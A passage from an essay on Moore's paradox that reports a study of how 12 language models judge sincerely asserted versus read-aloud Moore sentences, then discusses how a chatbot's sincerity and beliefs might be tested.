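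Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise this absurdity. They told the models that Robin had sincerely said such a sentence and asked whether it made sense. The models generally judged that Moore's sentences made less sense than ordinary ones but more sense than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't make the models accept them more often. But when Robin was only reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points in models that reasoned before answering and 40 in models that didn't. For ordinary sentences, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points respectively. The models therefore seem to distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it aloud.

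The researchers also asked what Robin would say in various situations. In one, she has good evidence that something is true but doesn't believe it, like the man on the skywalk. Most models predicted that she would assert what she believed, against her evidence, and would not utter Moore's sentence. But when the researchers told the same models that she had uttered it and asked what situation she might be in, they often chose this one. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. Moore's name appeared in more than 89 per cent of some models' written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

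The evidence supports a gap between the two kinds of judgement, though the models' written reasoning may not reveal how they reached those judgements. But all the judgements are about Robin. A model could apply the rule perfectly to her and still assert things it doesn't believe*, or break the rule in judging her while its own assertions fit the rest of its dispositions. To test a model's sincerity, an experimenter would have to compare its own assertions with what it infers and does, and might also ask whether it believes what it has just said. A chatbot that says cobalt has atomic number 27, and then that as an AI it has no beliefs, comes close to uttering Moore's sentence itself. For a dispositionalist, this denial doesn't settle whether the chatbot believes* the number is 27, because its calculations and actions may still show that it does.
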